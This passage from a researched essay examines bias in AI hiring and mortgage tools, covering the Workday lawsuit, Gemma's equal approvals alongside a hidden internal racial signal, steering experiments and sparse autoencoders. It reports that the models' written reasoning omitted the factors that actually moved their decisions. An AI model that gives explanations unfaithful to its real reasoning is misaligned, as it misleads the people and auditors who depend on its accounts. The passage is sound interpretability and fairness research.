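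*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) found bias in the opposite direction. The study varied the wording of job postings and had six small open models rate how well each job suited a candidate. Postings with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered women's scores. Postings that asked for qualities such as a "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-white candidates by a large amount. The lower scores came mainly from the profiles stating gender or race outright, which few real résumés do. Even so, an employer that uses a small model can't rely on audits of large commercial ones, and no employer can rely on an audit that used a different posting from its own.

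Outcome audits are still better than written reasoning for detecting bias, for much the same reasons as with COMPAS. Written reasoning comes with every decision and takes no extra work to obtain, but in these experiments it usually left out the influence that mattered. But an audit result applies only to the version of the model and the kind of prompt that the auditor tested, so an employer would need to repeat the audit after changing either.

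### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used its AI screening tools and that they rejected him every time, sometimes within hours. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports that his résumé lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs argue could have indicated his race. The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the case continue as a disparate impact claim, meaning that an apparently neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group.

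Workday denies the allegations. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare an applicant's qualifications with the employer's requirements and "are not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics". Even if this is true, a model can respond to the name of a college without being trained to identify race, as Karvonen and Marks found. But their results don't support Mobley's claim, because a Morehouse affiliation helped candidates in their test. They also did not examine Workday's tools, which may work differently. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its tools on information about employers' existing staff, which could reproduce older patterns of hiring, but the company disputes this.

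The case has grown since 2023. On 16 May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people aged 40 or over to join a nationwide age discrimination claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this step as low. On 22 June 2026 the judge, Rita Lin, also let claims under California law go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that under this law Workday can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. The judge also allowed a disability claim based on proxies, such as gaps in a person's employment history (Insurance Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

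On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers, not Workday, decide whom to reject, and that each employer chooses whether to switch on the three disputed features and how to configure them. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

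The argument that employers make the decisions depends partly on how recruiters treat the scores. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with a racially biased AI. Even when the bias was moderate, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. If Workday's customers behave similarly, the score would still matter even when a recruiter makes the final choice. But the experiment used simulated recommendations, and real recruiters may be more careful or may not look at the scores at all.

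Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, since people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections. A proper outcome audit would compare how often older and younger applicants got through at both kinds of employer. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, and Workday says the data it had to hand over contain no ages. The 2026 audits by Gao and colleagues and by Vohra and Ravikiran can't provide that comparison, because they varied only the names.

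To remain in the age discrimination claim against Workday, a person must show that the company's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. A rejected applicant usually cannot know, because an employer's standard rejection email need not mention a score. She would need a record showing that a model had assessed her before she could ask whether the reasons given for her rejection were the ones that moved the model.

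## A mortgage model with equal approvals and a racial signal inside

A model that passes an audit of its decisions may still carry information about race in its internal representations. Tripathy and Buckmann found this in a language model acting as a mortgage underwriter, and they argue that auditors should test more than decisions (*Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, 2026). Both work at the Bank of England, but the paper is a preliminary draft and gives their views, not the Bank's.

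### Equal decisions and a growing difference

Tripathy and Buckmann wrote 1,500 pairs of invented US mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, county, loan amount and ratio of loan to property value, but one had a typically black name and the other a typically white one. The researchers gave the applications to Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and allowed it to answer only "approve" or "deny".

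Gemma approved 27.27% of the applicants with white names and 27.13% of those with black names. Its decision differed in only 22 pairs, favoring the white name in 12 and the black name in 10, a difference that could easily be chance. Its confidence was also about the same for both groups. It approved more applicants with good credit scores, so it was using relevant evidence. Two other open models, Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, also treated the groups equally.

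Tripathy and Buckmann then compared Gemma's internal representations at the last position in the text, where it is about to answer. For each layer they calculated the average difference within pairs:

μ = (1/N) Σ (h_B − h_W)

Here h_B and h_W are the representations of the two versions of an application, and N is the number of pairs. Since only the name differs, μ is the average effect of changing the name. The length of μ grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies a racial signal, then suppresses it just before answering.

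The difference was about 1% of the size of the whole representation both at layer 24, where it started to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked. Between those layers, it seems to have grown roughly in proportion to the rest of the representation.

### Steering the model

Activation steering tests whether such a difference can affect decisions, by changing the representation while the model is working and checking whether the answer changes. Tripathy and Buckmann used the formula

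h′ = h + d α μ

where h is the representation of one application at a chosen layer. The direction d is +1 for a push towards the black average and −1 for a push towards the white average. The strength α is 1 if the push equals the average effect of changing the name, but they used strengths of 5 to 40.

Suppose a representation is (10, 4) and μ is (0.1, −0.05), which is about 1% as long. The later layers approve an application if the second number is more than 0.3 times the first.

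| Strength α | Representation | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 4) | 1.00 | Approve |
| 1 | (10.1, 3.95) | 0.92 | Approve |
| 10 | (11, 3.5) | 0.20 | Approve |
| 40 | (14, 2) | −2.20 | Deny |

The main test used 100 pairs of applicants, in which Gemma had approved 32 applicants with white names and 31 with black names. The researchers pushed Gemma's activations for the 32 approved white-named applicants towards the average for black-named applicants. At a strength of 40, this turned almost all of the approvals into refusals when applied between layers 18 and 24, but it had little effect in earlier or later layers.

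Tripathy and Buckmann also took the difference from layer 46 and added it at layer 24. All 32 approvals became refusals at a strength of only 10. They take this to mean that the late difference still carries information relevant to the decision, which the late layers have learned to ignore. But the difference at layer 46 is much longer than the one at layer 24, and they do not report scaling the two to the same length, so some of the extra effect may come from the greater length.

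### An asymmetry that is hard to interpret

Steering the model towards the black average could make it refuse a white-named applicant it had approved, but steering it towards the white average rarely made it approve a black-named applicant it had refused. Tripathy and Buckmann see this as a directional bias that no audit of outcomes could reveal.

However, this comparison mixes the difference between approvals and refusals with the difference between the two directions. Any strong disturbance might make a cautious underwriting model refuse. A fairer test would compare the 32 white-named approvals with the 31 black-named approvals pushed the opposite way. Tripathy and Buckmann ran that test, but their text does not state the result clearly.

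The asymmetry was reversed in Qwen, where steering worked best on applicants with black-sounding names and in later layers. In Llama, steering strong enough to have an effect often left the model unable to give either permitted answer properly. A directional effect in one model is therefore weak evidence of a general prejudice against black borrowers.

As a placebo test, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group. The average difference was much smaller, and steering with it reversed far fewer approvals. The original difference therefore probably did not come only from ordinary variation between names. The placebo is less convincing as a test of steering, because multiplying a shorter vector by the same 40 changes the model's activations less. They report no placebo of equal length, which would show whether the reversals depend on the vector's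 direction or only on its size.

### Looking for race in single features

Tripathy and Buckmann also tried to find a part of the representation that stood for race. A single number in a language model rarely has a clear meaning, because the model spreads many concepts over the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a representation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe the autoencoders used in the mortgage study with two formulas:

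f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the representation and f lists how active each feature is. The function σ sets weak activations to zero. The second formula rebuilds the representation, x̂, by adding up the active features, each of which is a direction stored as a column of W_dec. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to minimize

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the error in rebuilding x, and the second adds a penalty λ for every active feature. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild x exactly as 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Using the third gives a smaller penalty because only one feature is active. Neuronpedia displays features of this kind.

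Tripathy and Buckmann used dictionaries of about 16,000 features at four layers and ranked the features by how much their activity depended on the race suggested by the name, after accounting for the rest of the application. None of the top features was recognizably related to race. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that the information may be spread over many features, or that the dictionaries were too small.

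Both explanations are plausible. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page, which covers a smaller model in the same family, generally recommends dictionaries of 64,000 or 256,000 features. But a dictionary can also break up the concept a researcher is looking for. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) call such splitting pervasive. A dictionary for the mortgage model might similarly split race among features for particular names.

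A small dictionary can be enough in other settings. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used dictionaries of the same size on two models from the older Gemma 2 family. They looked for features that predicted whether a hospital patient was black or white from discharge notes, only 4.3% of which mentioned race. The best feature responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use and incarceration.

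Ahsan and Wallace then made this feature more active and asked the models whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Doing the same with a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points. As in the résumé experiments, the models' written reasoning never mentioned race.

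Switching the feature off reduced the share of black patients in invented case histories of cocaine abuse from 88% to 46%. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes reduced it only to 64%. In more realistic tasks, where the model assessed actual patient notes, switching the feature off was not a reliable remedy.

### What strong interventions can prove

As with ActiVis, a difference between representations does not prove a difference in treatment. The best evidence for this is the audit, in which changing the name on an application altered only 22 of 1,500 decisions, in no consistent direction. Changing the name produces the difference at the strength it would have in a real application. At a strength of 40, the added vector was about 40% as long as the entire representation, which is probably far from anything a real application would produce.

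Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show why this matters. An intervention can put a network into a state that no real input produces, and so switch on parts that normally do nothing. Their example is a tiny network with four inputs, a, b, c and d, and three units:

- Unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- Unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)
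- Unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network adds up the units and chooses class A if the total is above zero. Class A contains the inputs (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The average class A input minus the average class B input is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The last two rows of the table show the class B inputs with this difference added.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
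|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering at a strength of 1 moves both B inputs into class A, as a researcher would expect. But the first input gets there only through unit 3, which is inactive for every real input, so the researcher would learn nothing about how the network normally decides.

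This may not happen often in practice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) steered four language models on simple choices, such as "he" or "she" and "is" or "are". When adding an average difference produced the intended answer, the answer almost never depended on neurons outside their normal range. To see what their check could miss, Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in the models. The check caught 80% to 94% of the cases that relied on a pathway when individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of neurons was unusual.

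These results make the mortgage experiment somewhat more believable, but Liu and Chen used steering strengths of at most 5 and much simpler decisions. Steering has shown that Gemma's later layers can respond to a large push in this direction, but not that they respond to an ordinary name.

### How models represent a person's competence

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a signal more directly relevant to a decision than race itself. They gave three open models sentences typical of experts, such as a claim to have studied a topic for years, and others typical of novices. Subtracting the average representation of the novice sentences from that of the expert ones gave an expertise direction, e. A person's expertise score is how far the representation h of a text about them lies along it:

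E = h · e / ‖e‖

They then asked the models questions from 20 occupations and added a remark such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm Hispanic". The scores were, sensibly, higher for adults than for children. They also varied with race, gender and income, though not always in line with stereotypes. Gemma 2 9B, for instance, gave high scores to people who described themselves as black, Hispanic or on a low income. The reading level of the models' answers changed with income but hardly changed with race or gender.

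The direction could also affect hiring. Steering Gemma 2 2B towards expertise raised the share of candidates it would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and steering it away lowered the share to 24.8%. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behaviour underestimate the bias inside models.

Their hiring results give this conclusion little support. The models hired black and white candidates, and men and women, at similar rates, but the paper's appendix reports no significant differences in the expertise scores either. If both are equal, the experiment has not found a hidden bias. For the question experiment, a caption reports no significant differences by race or gender, which conflicts with the main text. In Llama 3 8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the direction may not measure competence in that model.

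### When a lender should look inside

Tripathy and Buckmann want auditors to combine both kinds of test. A developer would have to show that adding the average difference for race, gender or age at sensitive layers does not systematically change decisions. They leave open whether a model should contain no such information, since the information may have legitimate uses.

The best argument for their proposal is that a model that treats applicants equally under one prompt may not do so under another. Karvonen and Marks found this when they added realistic details to their hiring prompts. Like the original hiring prompts, the mortgage applications lacked such details, giving only a name and five facts about the loan and the borrower. A racial signal inside the model is a good reason to repeat the audit with the documents and instructions a lender would use.

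Inspecting a model's internal representations matters more if another program uses them directly. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), researchers showed models pictures of people whose gender was unclear. Some models represented a florist or a nurse as female but answered "male" when they had to choose. A search engine that compared pictures by these representations wouldn't use the models' answers, so an audit of those answers would be little help to its users. A bank would have the same problem if it fed a language model's internal numbers into its own credit model, though it could still audit the credit model's decisions.

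An internal test can also help explain a disparity that an audit has already found. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations and found that they favored women and black candidates and penalized disabled ones. It then found that the later training meant to make models behave well had shifted their internal representation of disability towards lower odds of hiring, and their representations of race and gender towards higher odds.

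Removing an internal signal would be riskier in a model that already treats people equally. Karvonen and Marks reduced hiring bias by editing models' internal representations, but in *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), removing the gender direction from a model that makes recommendations increased the difference between its outputs for men and women.

The proposed steering test also needs a limit on its strength, because a large enough push could probably make almost any model fail. A regulator could start with the range of differences that real names produce and require a placebo direction of the same length. If only the racial direction changed decisions within that range, the lender would have a problem to fix. If decisions changed only at 40 times the natural difference, a refused applicant would have little reason to think her name had counted against her, and race would not belong among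 the reasons the law requires the lender to give.
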